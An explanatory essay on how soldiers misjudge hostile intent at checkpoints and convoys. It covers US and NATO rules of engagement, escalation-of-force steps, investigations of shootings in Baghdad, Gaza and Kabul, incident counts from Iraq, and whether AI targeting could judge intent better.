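# How soldiers misjudge hostile intent, and whether AI could judge it better

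## Hostile intent and escalation of force explained

Soldiers who guard a checkpoint or ride in a convoy often have only seconds to judge whether an approaching stranger means to attack. The typical case is a car that fails to slow down. A suicide bomber will keep driving, but so may a parent who has turned round to settle a child in the back seat. The two look much the same to a gunner, who can judge only by the car, its speed and its distance. A gunner who misjudges the driver may let a bomber kill everyone at the post, or may kill a civilian and perhaps a whole family.

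The gunner is trying to judge what US military rules call "hostile intent". The rules allow soldiers who perceive it to shoot before anyone has attacked them. This judgement became routine in Afghanistan. Gaston (2017), in *When Looks Could Kill*, reports that the legal team for one US battalion there took at least one or two calls a day from soldiers who wanted advice on hostile intent or self-defence. Armies now also use AI to find and choose targets, which raises the question of whether software would misjudge hostile intent less often than soldiers do, or only in different ways.

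Drivers have many innocent reasons for not stopping. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), a report by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, draws on about 50 interviews, mostly with US soldiers, veterans and military lawyers. Interviewees recalled drivers who had never encountered a checkpoint before, had bad brakes, had the radio on and missed the warning shots, or were drunk, on the phone or without their glasses. One driver was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital.

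### The definitions in the US rules

The standing rules of engagement (SROE) are the permanent US military rules on when forces abroad may use force, in self-defence or to carry out a mission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the current version in June 2005 as Instruction 3121.01B, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy after a freedom of information request. Its unclassified core defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that the US has designated for protection. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of these. The definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, that would block US forces from doing their job.

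A hostile act has already begun, while hostile intent concerns an act that has not happened yet. Either one gives a unit commander the right and the obligation to defend the unit. Individual soldiers may defend themselves on the same grounds unless their commander has limited that right.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic splits hostile intent into three elements: there is a threat, the threat is of force against the US or the people and property it protects, and the force is imminent. At a checkpoint the second element is usually easy to judge, since the people at risk are the gunner and the rest of the squad. The other two depend on what the driver intends and will do in the next few seconds.

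The word "imminent" causes the most trouble. Under the rules, soldiers assess "all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time", anyone at any level can make the assessment, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". That last clause removes the ordinary meaning of the word and sets no outer limit in its place. The four earlier versions of the standing rules did not include it. Major Eric Montalvo, a Marine lawyer whose 2013 article both the clinic and Gaston draw on, traced the change to the Bush administration's 2002 national security strategy, in which the US claimed a right to strike threats before they had fully formed. Gaston explains that the US treats a soldier's self-defence as an offshoot of the state's own right of self-defence, so the country's looser idea of imminence was extended to individual soldiers.

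The rules put conditions on the response. Soldiers should give a warning and a chance to withdraw "when time and circumstances permit". Force must be proportionate, meaning it may exceed the threat but should not exceed what is needed to deal with it decisively. Force must also be necessary, but under the Department of Defense text, necessity exists whenever a force commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent. This makes the necessity test close to circular, because a soldier who wrongly concludes that a driver is hostile has also concluded that force is necessary. The decision to use force therefore depends almost entirely on the first judgement.

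### NATO's narrower wording

In joint operations, US forces generally follow NATO's rules but keep their own right of self-defence. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic gives NATO's definition of imminent as "manifest, instant and overwhelming", and the US Army's 2015 legal handbook acknowledged that this is the more restrictive standard. However, NATO doctrine has each member apply self-defence under its own national law.

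Gaston compared four of those members (the US, Britain, France and Germany) using more than 75 interviews. The three European states base a soldier's self-defence on domestic criminal law, much as for a civilian under attack at home, and they take "imminent" to mean immediate. For vaguer threats, separate rules of engagement let their troops fire on someone who showed hostile intent even where self-defence did not apply. Those armies counted such fire as offensive force, so it needed authorisation, which commanders could withhold. One British rule allowed attacks on anyone showing hostile intent "not constituting an imminent attack", and by May 2009 the British command in Helmand had made it a standing permission for its troops. Chris De Cock, a retired colonel and former senior legal adviser at the EU's military headquarters, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale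 Combat Operations* (2024) that states introduced these extra rules to fill the gap between the broad American idea of self-defence and the narrow European one.

An American and a German soldier can therefore mean different things by "hostile intent". The American means a situation that triggers a right of self-defence, which no policy directive can take away, while the German means one that self-defence does not cover.

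### Whether the 2005 rules still apply

The 2005 rules still appear to apply. The 2015 legal handbook reported that a revision had been due in 2014, but the Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) still based its chapter on rules of engagement on the 2005 instruction, 3121.01B. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" for the operation against Iran. An article published that week, *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), still treated the instruction as the basis of the US system. In June, the admiral in charge of US forces in the Middle East sent his commanders a memo about their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman described it as a general reminder, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026).

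There is no public sign that Hegseth's remark or the memo changed the definition of hostile intent. But commanders add their own rules for each mission and usually keep them classified, and ordinary soldiers get a short version on a pocket card, so the instructions a gunner receives could change a good deal even if the definition stayed the same for twenty years.

### Status, conduct and visible signs

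US rules allow soldiers to target people based on either status or conduct. Status-based targeting applies to members of a force that the proper US authority has declared hostile. Troops may attack them on sight, even if they are asleep in barracks. Conduct-based targeting, which includes self-defence against hostile intent, applies to anyone else, such as the driver of an unknown car, who can become a lawful target only because of what they are doing or seem about to do.

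In practice, self-defence can be hard to separate from targeting people by status. Montalvo argued that the looser idea of imminence had led some troops to pick out "hostile" people by how they looked, which amounts to a judgement of status under the name of self-defence. Gaston describes a case that fits this argument, in which a British journalist on patrol with US soldiers in Helmand watched them shoot a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can. Afghans used such cans to carry water and fuel, and insurgents also made bombs out of them. The man turned out to have no weapon or bomb-making materials. The soldiers then asked for permission to shoot whoever came for the body, and their superiors refused.

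The soldiers in that case inferred a plan from a can. Every judgement of hostile intent is a similar inference, because nobody can observe an intention directly. In the rules, "demonstrated" hostile intent really means behaviour that soldiers take as a sign of it. Someone digging beside a road may be planting a bomb or making an irrigation ditch. A man on a phone may be reporting a convoy's position or calling his mother. Gaston also quotes a US training example in which a vehicle "purposefully speeding directly at you" counts as a hostile act. A gunner can see the vehicle speeding closer, but has to infer that the driver is doing it on purpose.

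In the Department of Defense release of the standing rules, the chapters on sea and air operations both warn that no list of actions will define hostile intent in all cases. Censors blacked out most of the examples that follow, but the air chapter still shows some things to consider before firing on an aircraft: it may be in distress, its crew may be lost or defecting, or hijackers may have control. The definitions that apply to soldiers on the ground come with no such list of innocent explanations.

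### The escalation steps

Escalation of force (EOF) is the sequence of signals and warnings that soldiers go through, when they have time, before they shoot. They use it mostly at checkpoints and around convoys, where unknown people come close to troops all day long. The US version has a mnemonic, the "5 Ss", and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic gives it in this form:

1. Shout, or use hand signals or an air horn, to get the person's attention.
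2. Shock, with something non-lethal such as a dazzling laser or a spotlight.
3. Show the weapon and the readiness to use it.
4. Take a split second to look again and reassess.
5. Shoot to disable or to kill.

Units had their own variants. Sergeant Graham Phillips, who served in Iraq, described aiming a laser at the ground in front of the car and then at the windscreen, firing a warning shot to the side, firing into the engine block, and only then shooting through the windscreen.

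Soldiers used an older list (shout, show, shove, warning shot, shoot to kill) to keep their response in proportion after they had decided that someone was hostile. The later list is meant to help them make that decision. Army lawyers came to call it a "threat assessment process", and troops in Iraq were instructed to use the steps to determine whether hostile intent existed.

This matters because soldiers then treat the driver's reaction as evidence of intent. One Army lawyer told the clinic that if a car keeps speeding after a warning shot, soldiers assume the driver has noticed the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose, and so presumably means harm. Each of these assumptions can be wrong, and the rules can't be used to work out how often, because that depends on how drivers behave.

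### The dispute over the breadth of the rule

Critics of the American rule say it leaves too much to individual judgment. A Marine lawyer told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, "You know it when you see it". Brigadier General Richard Gross, then legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that hostile intent is "going to look different to everybody". Critics also say the rule is too broad. An Army lawyer who had served in both wars said that the American notion of imminence, read literally, "almost goes to infinity".

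The clinic wants a narrower definition of imminent and more guidance on how to recognise a threat. Several of the experts it consulted favoured NATO's wording, and Montalvo wanted to return to the pre-2005 meaning. The clinic also points to the 2005 document's own rules for using force inside the United States as a model. They describe an imminent threat as someone who has the capability to kill or badly injure and demonstrates the intent to do so. A handbook from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo also requires both capability and intent.

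Gaston records at length soldiers' serious objections to narrower rules. A British soldier said that such rules brought "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Taliban fighters learned that some armies would not shoot an unarmed man, so they fired and then dropped their weapons. Narrow rules can also lead to civilian deaths. In the Central African Republic in 2013 and 2014, according to a human rights investigator, French troops had so little freedom to act that armed gangs taunted them by throwing pieces of their victims' flesh at them. Defenders of the American rule can add that it allows soldiers to shoot but does not require them to. When they had time, US soldiers often called a commander or a lawyer before shooting, and the advice was frequently to hold fire.

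De Cock objects to restrictive rules for a different reason. He argues that troops in a full-scale war need only the authority to attack declared hostile forces and civilians who take a direct part in the fighting, and that rules borrowed from peacetime policing confuse them. He also insists that a shot in self-defence during a war is still legally an attack, so soldiers must distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions before firing. But this is little help to the gunner at the checkpoint, who cannot tell whether the driver is taking part in the fighting.

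Much of the argument over imminence, then, is about people other than the driver. A stricter definition of imminence would protect the man digging by the road and the man on the phone, whose attack, if there is one, may be minutes or hours away. It would do less for someone in a fast car thirty metres from the barrier. If that car carries a bomb, the threat is immediate under any definition, and because any car might carry one, a test of capability rules out almost nobody. The critics' case for better guidance and training still holds, but their case for a new definition, though strong for some kinds of shooting, is fairly weak for shootings at checkpoints.

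### False alarms, misses and base rates

The two sides are weighing two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless person whom soldiers judge to be hostile. A miss is an attacker whom they judge to be harmless. A gunner with the same view and the same few seconds to decide can make fewer of one error only by making more of the other. Firing earlier, for example, stops more bombers but also kills more harmless people. Reducing both errors takes better information, which can come from more distance, more time or a sign that distinguishes bombers from everyone else.

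Misses are also easier to notice than false alarms. A miss usually leads to an explosion, so everyone knows that someone judged wrongly. A false alarm is discovered only if somebody searches the car, identifies the dead and writes down what they found.

How often each error occurs depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people or vehicles encountered that are really hostile. At most checkpoints on most days, that share is very low. Bombers may well ignore warnings more often than ordinary drivers do, but ordinary drivers so outnumber them that most cars that ignore a warning can still be harmless. One Army officer told the clinic that "nine times out of ten" a person who came too close just wasn't paying attention. The phrase is a figure of speech rather than a count, but it suggests that soldiers knew most of their alarms were false.

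### What AI targeting covers

AI targeting is software that detects, classifies, ranks or selects targets, with or without a person approving each attack. Simple systems mark the vehicles in a drone's video feed. Others label each vehicle as a tank or a lorry, match a face or a phone to a name on a list, or rank possible targets for a commander to consider. The most autonomous systems are weapons that choose a target and attack it with no further human decision. Specialists disagree about where this last category begins. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons while "no one can agree" on what an autonomous weapon is.

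Most of these systems identify objects or people and do not judge intent, partly because a classifier needs many correctly labeled examples. An analyst can confirm from a photograph that an object is a tank, but not that a driver meant to attack. The driver's intent becomes clear only later, if at all, and real attackers are so rare that there are few examples to collect. Commanders facing a declared hostile force also mostly want identification, because an enemy tank is a target whatever its crew intends.

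Software can detect behaviour that may be a sign of intent, such as a car speeding up or a man digging at night. It may do this sooner and more reliably than a soldier's naked eye, but somebody still has to decide what the behaviour means. The systems that come closest to judging a threat by behaviour defend ships and bases against missiles, and they treat a fast object on a collision course as an attack. They can do so because there is hardly any innocent explanation for a missile on that course, whereas there are many for a car heading for a checkpoint.

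## What investigations of single shootings found

On the evening of 4 March 2005, US soldiers near Baghdad airport fired at a Toyota Corolla that did not stop for them. It was carrying three Italians. Nicola Calipari, a senior officer in the military intelligence service SISMI, had just secured the release of Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whom kidnappers had held for a month. His colleague Andrea Carpani was driving them to the airport. A bullet killed Calipari as he shielded Sgrena with his body, and the other two were wounded.

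Two governments investigated Calipari's death, and Italian prosecutors then took the gunner to court. That lets readers follow the misjudgement almost second by second, which is rare for a checkpoint shooting.

### The roadblock near Baghdad airport

The soldiers were there to hold back traffic until the US ambassador's convoy had passed, according to *Sentenza n.31171/2008* (2008), the ruling by Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, that ended the case. The Army calls this kind of roadblock a blocking position, because soldiers there turn cars away without searching them. The unit expected a short job but waited well over an hour, as Ann Scott Tyson of the Washington Post explained in PBS's *U.S., Italy Issue Reports on Checkpoint Death*. During that time the soldiers turned back 15 to 30 vehicles.

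The soldiers used two imaginary lines across the road. When a car crossed the outer one, the alert line, they shone lights at it. If it crossed the warning line, closer in, they could fire warning shots. They knew roughly where the lines were, but no sign marked them for drivers, and a bend of nearly 90 degrees hid the roadblock from approaching cars. Italian investigators put the alert line about 120 metres from the first military vehicle, which was closer than usual.

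The gunner was Specialist Mario Lozano of the New York National Guard. In the American reconstruction, he first saw the Corolla about 140 metres away, travelling at roughly 50 miles an hour. The Irish Times' *US issues report clearing troops who shot Italian* says the Army's investigators found that the driver did not react to a searchlight and a green laser, and that Lozano then dropped the spotlight, took the machine gun in both hands and fired. He fired about 40 rounds in about four seconds, and 11 of them hit the car. The car took at most seven seconds to go from the alert line to a standstill.

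By those figures, Lozano had very little time for judgement. A car at 50 miles an hour covers about 22 metres a second, so the Corolla was less than a second short of the alert line when he first saw it. Firing took four of the seven seconds, which left him three at most to shine a light on the car, see that it was not slowing, put down one piece of equipment and pick up another. Under the escalation steps, a soldier signals, waits and then looks again, but Lozano cannot have waited more than a second or two.

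Carpani had the same three seconds to notice the light, work out who was shining it and brake. The warning shots gave him almost no extra time, because Lozano fired first to the side and then at the engine block, all within the same four seconds. A car at that speed needs more than 50 metres to stop even on a dry road, and this road was wet.

### What the gunner and the driver knew

Lozano knew that every earlier car had turned back when the soldiers used their lights, and that the Corolla was coming faster and had not turned. Nobody had told him that an Italian rescue team was on the road. From his position, the spotlight had worked all evening as a test of drivers' intent, so the Corolla looked like a threat when it did not turn back.

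The test was weaker than it looked. If one harmless driver in thirty is too distracted to react to the light in time, there is still about an even chance that twenty harmless drivers in a row will all turn back. A gunner would therefore expect to see runs of 15 to 30 obedient cars even at a roadblock where a harmless driver will eventually fail to stop.

Carpani may well have been that driver. According to The Irish Times' *Italian report on Baghdad killing rejects US findings*, the Italian investigators believed he was driving carefully because the road was wet and he was approaching a tight bend, and that he was also talking on his mobile phone. There was no sign to warn him of the roadblock. A driver who comes round a bend at night into a spotlight sees mostly glare, and cannot tell that the people behind it are American soldiers who want him to turn round.

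So both men acted sensibly on what they knew, but each lacked a fact that would have changed his mind. Lozano saw the light as an order and thought Carpani had refused it. If the Italian account is right, Carpani did not know that anyone was giving him an order.

The Army's investigators gave much weight to a different missing fact: the Italians had told the Americans that Calipari was in Baghdad, but not why. They wrote, in findings excerpted in JURIST's *Report on shooting of Italian agent* (2005), that "prior coordination might have prevented this tragedy". Maurizio Molinari of La Stampa, who appeared alongside Tyson on PBS, guessed that the Italians kept quiet because their country's policy was to pay ransoms and they feared the Americans would step in. The Italian investigators replied that US commanders "without doubt" knew Calipari was there, since he had quarters at their base, and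 that advance notice could not have helped because the rescuers had no fixed route.

I think the Italians have the stronger argument, at least about checkpoints in general.

Notifying headquarters would have saved Calipari only if the gunner had also received the notice and a description of the car. A sign before the bend could have stopped any driver, including Iraqis, whose trips no embassy would have reported.

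### Two governments, two reports

Brigadier General Peter Vangjel finished the American investigation on 29 April 2005. He called the death a "tragic accident" and recommended no disciplinary action. American Forces Press Service's *Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'* (2005) reports that he found no negligence by the soldiers. Italy had taken part in the inquiry but refused to sign its conclusions, and published its own report a few days later.

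China Daily (2005) reported that the Italians did not object to many of the American findings of fact and found no evidence that the soldiers had killed Calipari deliberately. Sgrena had suggested that she might have been a target, but Italy's foreign minister called that idea totally unfounded. The main disputes between the two sides were over the car's speed, the warnings and who was to blame.

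An American official first put the car's speed at more than 100 miles an hour. The soldiers estimated 50, and the Italians said it was about half that. No instrument recorded the speed. The soldiers judged it by eye, at night, from almost straight ahead of the car, where speed is hard to judge. Physical evidence might have settled the question, but the Americans moved their vehicles and cleared the road. Human Rights Watch (2005) also criticised the unit for destroying its duty logs.

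A slower car would count against the gunner, because he would have had about twice as long to look again, and a car at 25 miles an hour looks less like an attack. But Carpani would also have had twice as long to respond to the light, so the Italian version depends heavily on there having been little or no warning. Sgrena said, "There was no alert." The foreign minister gave the Italian parliament a slightly different account, in which the car slowed almost to a stop when a strong light came on, and the shooting started then. If so, Carpani was obeying the signal when Lozano fired. There is no recording that could show which version is right.

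The evidence about the roadblock itself is much firmer. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the company had put out no warning signs or speed bumps, although soldiers can easily carry both. Two years earlier, US commanders had told the group that they had identified many problems in their checkpoint procedures and were correcting them. The Italian investigators, quoted in The Washington Times (2005), called the organisation of the roadblock "to say the least deficient". Even the American investigators recommended clearer signs and wanted soldiers to think about what an approaching driver could see.

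Vangjel's finding on negligence and the Italian criticism can both be right, because soldiers may follow the procedures they have been taught at a roadblock that is likely to produce false alarms. The Irish Times reported the personal opinion of Roberto Calderoli, an Italian minister, that if the soldiers had kept to their rules, the rules must be at fault. The site was probably a bigger part of the problem than the rules, because a stricter definition of imminence would not have stopped a gunner who believed that a bomber was seconds away. A sign, a row of cones or a longer view of the road might have kept him from believing that.

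The Italian investigators also blamed the soldiers' tension and inexperience, which they said led to "instinctive and ill-controlled" reactions. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The unit had sat for over an hour on one of the most dangerous roads in Iraq, but the same soldiers had turned back every earlier car without hurting anyone.

### The failed prosecution in Rome

In February 2007 a judge in Rome ordered Lozano to stand trial for homicide and attempted homicide. The trial opened that April without him, as JURIST (2008) recounts. According to Oxford Public International Law's *Lozano v Italy* (2008), the core of the defence was that he was immune because he had acted as an organ of the United States in the performance of his duties, rather than that he had judged the car reasonably.

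The Rome court dismissed the case on 25 October 2007 for lack of jurisdiction. The Corte di Cassazione sets out its three grounds:

- Under a customary "law of the flag", only the country that sends troops abroad may try them for what they do there.
- A UN Security Council resolution of June 2004, with the letters and occupation orders that went with it, left each country in the coalition in charge of its own personnel.
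- No other country had a competing claim, and in any case the US Department of Justice had already looked at the matter and closed it, on the view that Lozano had followed the rules of engagement for the roadblock.

The prosecutors appealed. They denied that any such customary law existed and argued that the UN arrangements shielded coalition soldiers only from Iraqi courts, not from the courts of other coalition countries. They also cited Italian statutes that gave the Rome court jurisdiction over crimes that foreigners committed in Iraq against Italians on the mission. On the third ground, they said nothing in the American military report showed that the US had exercised jurisdiction over Lozano.

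In 2008 the Corte di Cassazione agreed with the prosecutors about the law of the flag. It held that states had steadily limited the principle since the Second World War, notably in the 1951 NATO treaty that divides jurisdiction over troops between the sending and host countries. The court still ruled for Lozano. In a note on the judgment, the Italian jurist Ferrajolo explains that it relied on functional immunity, the customary rule that one state's courts do not try another state's officials for their official acts. A war crime would have been an exception, but the court decided that the killing was not one. Ferrajolo found the result disappointing for the victims but more in line with international law than the lower court's reasoning.

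The litigation therefore added almost nothing to what is known about the shooting. No court heard Lozano and Carpani cross-examined about the car's speed, the light or the warning burst, or ruled on whether a reasonable gunner would have seen hostile intent.

### The ambulances near Rafah

The soldiers' account in the Calipari case was open to dispute. Twenty years later, a video from southern Gaza proved that the Israeli army's first account of a shooting there was wrong on a central point.

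Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli troops near Rafah killed 15 rescue workers in a series of shootings. The dead were Red Crescent medics, civil defence workers and a UN employee. The army first said its troops had fired on vehicles "advancing suspiciously" towards them without headlights or emergency signals. Video from the phone of one of the dead medics later showed clearly marked ambulances and a fire engine driving with their headlights on and emergency lights flashing. The army then withdrew that part of its account and attributed the mistake to the soldiers' reports.

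The army published the results of an internal inquiry on 20 April 2025, which described one misjudgement leading to another. Troops lying in wait had already fired on an ambulance that they took for a Hamas vehicle. About an hour later, a convoy came looking for the missing crew. Soldiers watching by remote surveillance reported that several vehicles were approaching fast and that people were getting out quickly beside the first one. The deputy battalion commander in charge concluded that Hamas fighters had come to help their comrades, and ordered his men to fire. The inquiry attributed his failure to recognise the ambulances to poor visibility at night.

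If this account is true, the commander was already sure that the first vehicle was hostile, and so took the convoy's haste as evidence that it was hostile too. People who hurry towards a vehicle that soldiers have just shot up may be reinforcements, but they may equally be medics going to help the wounded. Nobody appears to have checked whether the judgement about the first vehicle was right.

There are good reasons to doubt the account. It comes from the army whose soldiers did the shooting, and the army dismissed the deputy commander for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report. Emergency lights are made to be seen at night, so darkness is a weak excuse for missing them. The inquiry also asserted that six of the dead belonged to Hamas, without publishing evidence, and the Red Crescent rejected its findings. By the army's own account, the troops later fired on a UN vehicle in breach of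 their orders, and an honest misreading of the convoy would not explain that.

### Hind Rajab

Five-year-old Hind Rajab died in Gaza City in early 2024, in the car in which she, an aunt, an uncle and four cousins were fleeing the fighting. Her 15-year-old cousin Layan Hamada rang the Palestinian Red Crescent. In the recording described in *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026), Layan told the dispatcher that a tank was approaching and that her family was dead. Seconds later there were more shots, and her screaming stopped. Hind was then the only one alive. The Red Crescent stayed on the line with her and sent an ambulance, but its two medics also died.

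The Israeli army first said that a preliminary inquiry had found none of its troops were near the car or within firing range. The recording made that hard to believe. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London that reconstructs attacks from images and sound, later counted 335 bullet holes in the car. It placed the tank that fired on Layan 13 to 23 metres away and argued that this was close enough for the crew to see the children inside. In August 2026 the army admitted that its troops had fired on the car, as AFP's *Israel army admits firing on car in death of five-year-old Hind Rajab* (2026) reported.

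This may not have been a misjudgement of hostile intent. A crew might have fired the first burst because it took a moving car in a combat zone for an attack. The later shots at a stationary car, and the killing of an ambulance crew some hours afterwards, are much harder to explain. Whoever was responsible for the area around Hind Rajab's car had most of an afternoon to assess the threat, far longer than the three seconds the gunner at the Baghdad roadblock could cite in his defence.

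The army's admission came on 19 August 2026 along with its first criminal investigations into troop conduct in the Gaza war, one into the Rajab killings and one into those near Rafah. *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings* (Ben Kimon and Crissy, 2026) reports that military prosecutors closed the files on a strike that killed World Central Kitchen aid workers and on two incidents involving Doctors Without Borders. Hind's grandmother told Frankel and Magdy that an Israeli investigation was not enough and asked for an international one. Criminal investigators can at least ask the soldiers whether they thought they were under threat or fired without caring who was in the vehicles, which the public evidence does not settle.

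### The suspected bomber at Abbey Gate

Misses are rarer in the case literature, and the best-known recent one may not have been the kind of miss people first thought. On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans in the crowd outside Abbey Gate, an entrance to the airport. Tyler Vargas-Andrews, a Marine sniper who lost an arm and a leg in the blast, told a congressional committee in March 2023 that his team had spotted the bomber before the attack. He said that the man matched a description from intelligence, that the team asked for permission to shoot, and that their battalion commander did not give it.

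According to that account, the snipers judged correctly and their superiors failed them. The rules would not have prevented the snipers from firing. The Congressional Record's *Volume 168, Number 121* (2022) reproduces a passage from the military's first investigation, which states that troops at the airport kept the right to fire on anyone who demonstrated hostile intent.

The Army reopened the case in 2023 and published a further review in April 2024. By then US officials had identified the bomber as Abdul Rahman al-Logari, a member of Islamic State. The snipers had photographed their suspect, and the review team used facial recognition to compare their photographs with known ones of al-Logari. The result was strongly negative, and the team concluded that the snipers had been watching a different man.

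The Army had an interest in this conclusion, since it cleared the commander of letting the bomber go. Facial recognition can also fail on a photograph taken at a distance. But the comparison is better evidence than a description from memory, because anyone with the photographs can repeat it. If it is right, permission to fire would have meant killing a man with no known connection to the bombing, and the bomber would still have attacked.

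The description was of little use in this setting because one that fits a bomber in a crowd of thousands will usually fit several other people too. Marines had noticed the crowd growing larger and more desperate the day before the attack, according to the part of the investigation in the Congressional Record's *Volume 168, Number 120* (2022). The Congressional Record's *Volume 168, Number 119* (2022) reports that bomb-disposal specialists worked out from the pattern of fragments that the bomber had stood directly across a canal from a platoon of Marines and had held a vest or backpack above his waist. Many people in that crowd must have been carrying bags.

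Three days later, a US drone crew and its commanders made the opposite error. They were looking for another bomber when they followed a white Toyota through Kabul and killed its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family. They had apparently mistaken containers of water for explosives.

### Testimony, hindsight and selection

Nearly everyone who testified about these shootings had something at stake. The soldiers and their commanders could face punishment, and Molinari suggested that Italy's government, weak at home, might gain from a quarrel with Washington. Witnesses' estimates of the Corolla's speed closely matched those interests. They may not have been lying, since a frightened gunner can honestly remember a car as faster than it was, but it can be hard to tell sincere testimony from self-serving testimony on paper. The accounts that changed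 most in these cases changed because of a recording or a photograph. Investigators had neither for the Baghdad roadblock, and the car's speed is still in dispute after two national inquiries.

Hindsight can make people look more harmless or more threatening than they did at the time. Readers who know that Calipari was a rescuer can easily see his car as harmless, but the gunner saw only headlights that kept coming. At Abbey Gate, the explosion made the snipers' suspect look guilty. Had nobody attacked that day, he would probably have been one more man who resembled a description, and the commander's refusal would have looked like ordinary caution. Investigators always start from the outcome, but to judge soldiers fairly they have to ask what the soldiers could have known before it.

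Even so, case reports are useful for explaining how a misjudgement happened. The Baghdad evidence makes it fairly clear that a hidden roadblock and a signal that drivers could misread created the conditions for the error. It also suggests cheap remedies that do not depend on who was telling the truth about the speed.

Investigations of single shootings cannot show how often soldiers are wrong. Investigators studied Lozano's roadblock only because his unit shot at a harmless driver there, so that one shooting among the 16 to 31 cars the unit dealt with that evening (3 to 6 per cent) cannot be used as a false-alarm rate. Nobody wrote a report on the roadblocks where every driver turned back. The choice of which deaths to investigate is also far from random. Calipari was an ally's intelligence officer, and people around the world heard a recording of Hind Rajab's voice. When the Israeli military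 announced its two criminal investigations, it had completed reviews of 150 incidents and reached decisions on five. Frankel and Magdy noted that its statement left out many other killings it had promised to examine. Calculating an error rate would require counting all the drivers whom soldiers stopped, turned back or shot, including those on the many nights when nothing went wrong.

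## What the counts of incidents show

The US command in Iraq began a partial count of this kind in early 2006, almost three years after the invasion. It covered only drivers who had alarmed soldiers. Over eight weeks, units reported more than 600 escalation-of-force incidents, according to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for US troops. About 5 per cent ended with the death of an Iraqi civilian and 11 per cent with an injury, or more than 30 deaths and 60 injuries.

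The count included drivers whom soldiers took for a threat but dealt with using only signals, so it is more informative than a list of shootings. At least 84 per cent of the incidents ended without a casualty.

More than 70 per cent of the incidents happened in daylight. The Israeli inquiry into the Rafah shootings blamed poor visibility at night, but most of the Iraqi drivers in this count alarmed soldiers who could see them reasonably well. Driving at night could still have been more dangerous, because most people drive by day, especially under a curfew. If 90 per cent of traffic moved in daylight, for example, a trip at night would have been almost four times as likely to end in an incident as one by day.

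Commanders had little to compare these weeks with. Their spokeswoman, Lieutenant Colonel Michelle Martin-Hing, said earlier tracking had been unreliable, though she agreed that the total killed and injured since 2003 could be well over a thousand. In June 2006 she gave Reuters a briefing document that put the average at seven deaths a week for 2005, falling to about one a week (Macdonald, 2006).

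### The leaked logs

A much larger count came from leaked US military logs. In 2010 several news organisations got early access to nearly 400,000 logs from Iraq, covering 2004 to 2009, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The Biggest Document Leak in History Exposes Real War* (2010). Bureau reporters searched them by hand and found 13,963 incidents at checkpoints and around convoys. According to the Bureau's *Iraq*, 832 people died in these incidents: 681 civilians, 120 insurgents, and 31 Iraqi soldiers and police.

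That is about one civilian death for every 20 incidents, close to the command's 5 per cent. Both counts rely on what units of the same army chose to report, so neither independently confirms the other, but their agreement suggests that the eight weeks in 2006 were fairly typical. The military's logs recorded 66,081 civilian deaths up to the end of 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WikiLeaks documents give Iraqis a fuller picture of war* (2010), so escalation of force caused about 1 per cent of them.

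A few logs record why a driver did not stop. In September 2008, soldiers in a convoy in north-western Iraq shouted and waved at an oncoming pickup truck, showed their weapons and fired warning shots. Then they killed the driver, an elderly man. His passengers said that he had cataracts and that the brakes did not work, so he could not see the first warnings or stop when he heard the shots.

### Why 15 per cent is not a success rate

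Of the 801 civilians and insurgents who died, 120 were insurgents, or about 15 per cent. That share does not measure how often soldiers made the right decision.

One decision to fire can kill several people. In June 2005 a Marine post in Ramadi fired on an Opel carrying eleven civilians, which had kept coming at 40 to 45 miles an hour despite hand signals. The family had put its children on the floor, and the Marines' shots, aimed at the front grille, went through the car at that height. Seven people died, including two children. Suicide car bombers nearly always drove alone, so Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-ranking US general in Iraq, wanted gunners to count a car's occupants. If each fatal mistake killed 1.5 people on average and each insurgent died alone, there were 454 fatal mistakes and 120 correct shootings, and the share of shootings that were correct rises to 21 per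 cent.

Some of the dead were bystanders whom nobody had judged hostile. Channel 4 News (2010) quoted a log in which a bullet bounced off concrete and killed a six-year-old 250 metres down the road. Al Jazeera counted more than 2,000 wounded civilians in the same logs, over 300 of them hit by ricochets from warning shots (*Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths*, reprinted by IslamWeb, 2010). Soldiers may have called some badly aimed shots ricochets.

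The labels are uncertain too, because the units that did the shooting usually decided who counted as an insurgent. In July 2007 US soldiers in Baghdad fired on a BMW, which burst into flames. They saw ammunition exploding inside, but the dead were apparently a man, a woman and two children. Nobody tried to find out who they were or why they had ammunition. Two years earlier, Iraqi special police had shot a pedestrian and insisted that he was a suicide bomber, even after his family arrived and said that he was mentally disabled. The police were proved wrong only when relatives rolled the body over and showed that there was no bomb. If no relatives had come, he might have stayed in the record as a bomber. Inter Press Service found a similar bias in data on Afghan night raids, where the coalition had counted civilian men as insurgents.

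The 120 do not include attackers who gave up or succeeded. A bomber who turned round at a warning shot left no evidence of what he had planned. If a bomber reached the convoy, staff would probably have logged the attack as a bombing. They might have done the same when soldiers correctly shot an attacker. Chiarelli described a gunner near Fallujah who fired on an approaching car that turned out to be full of explosives and blew up.

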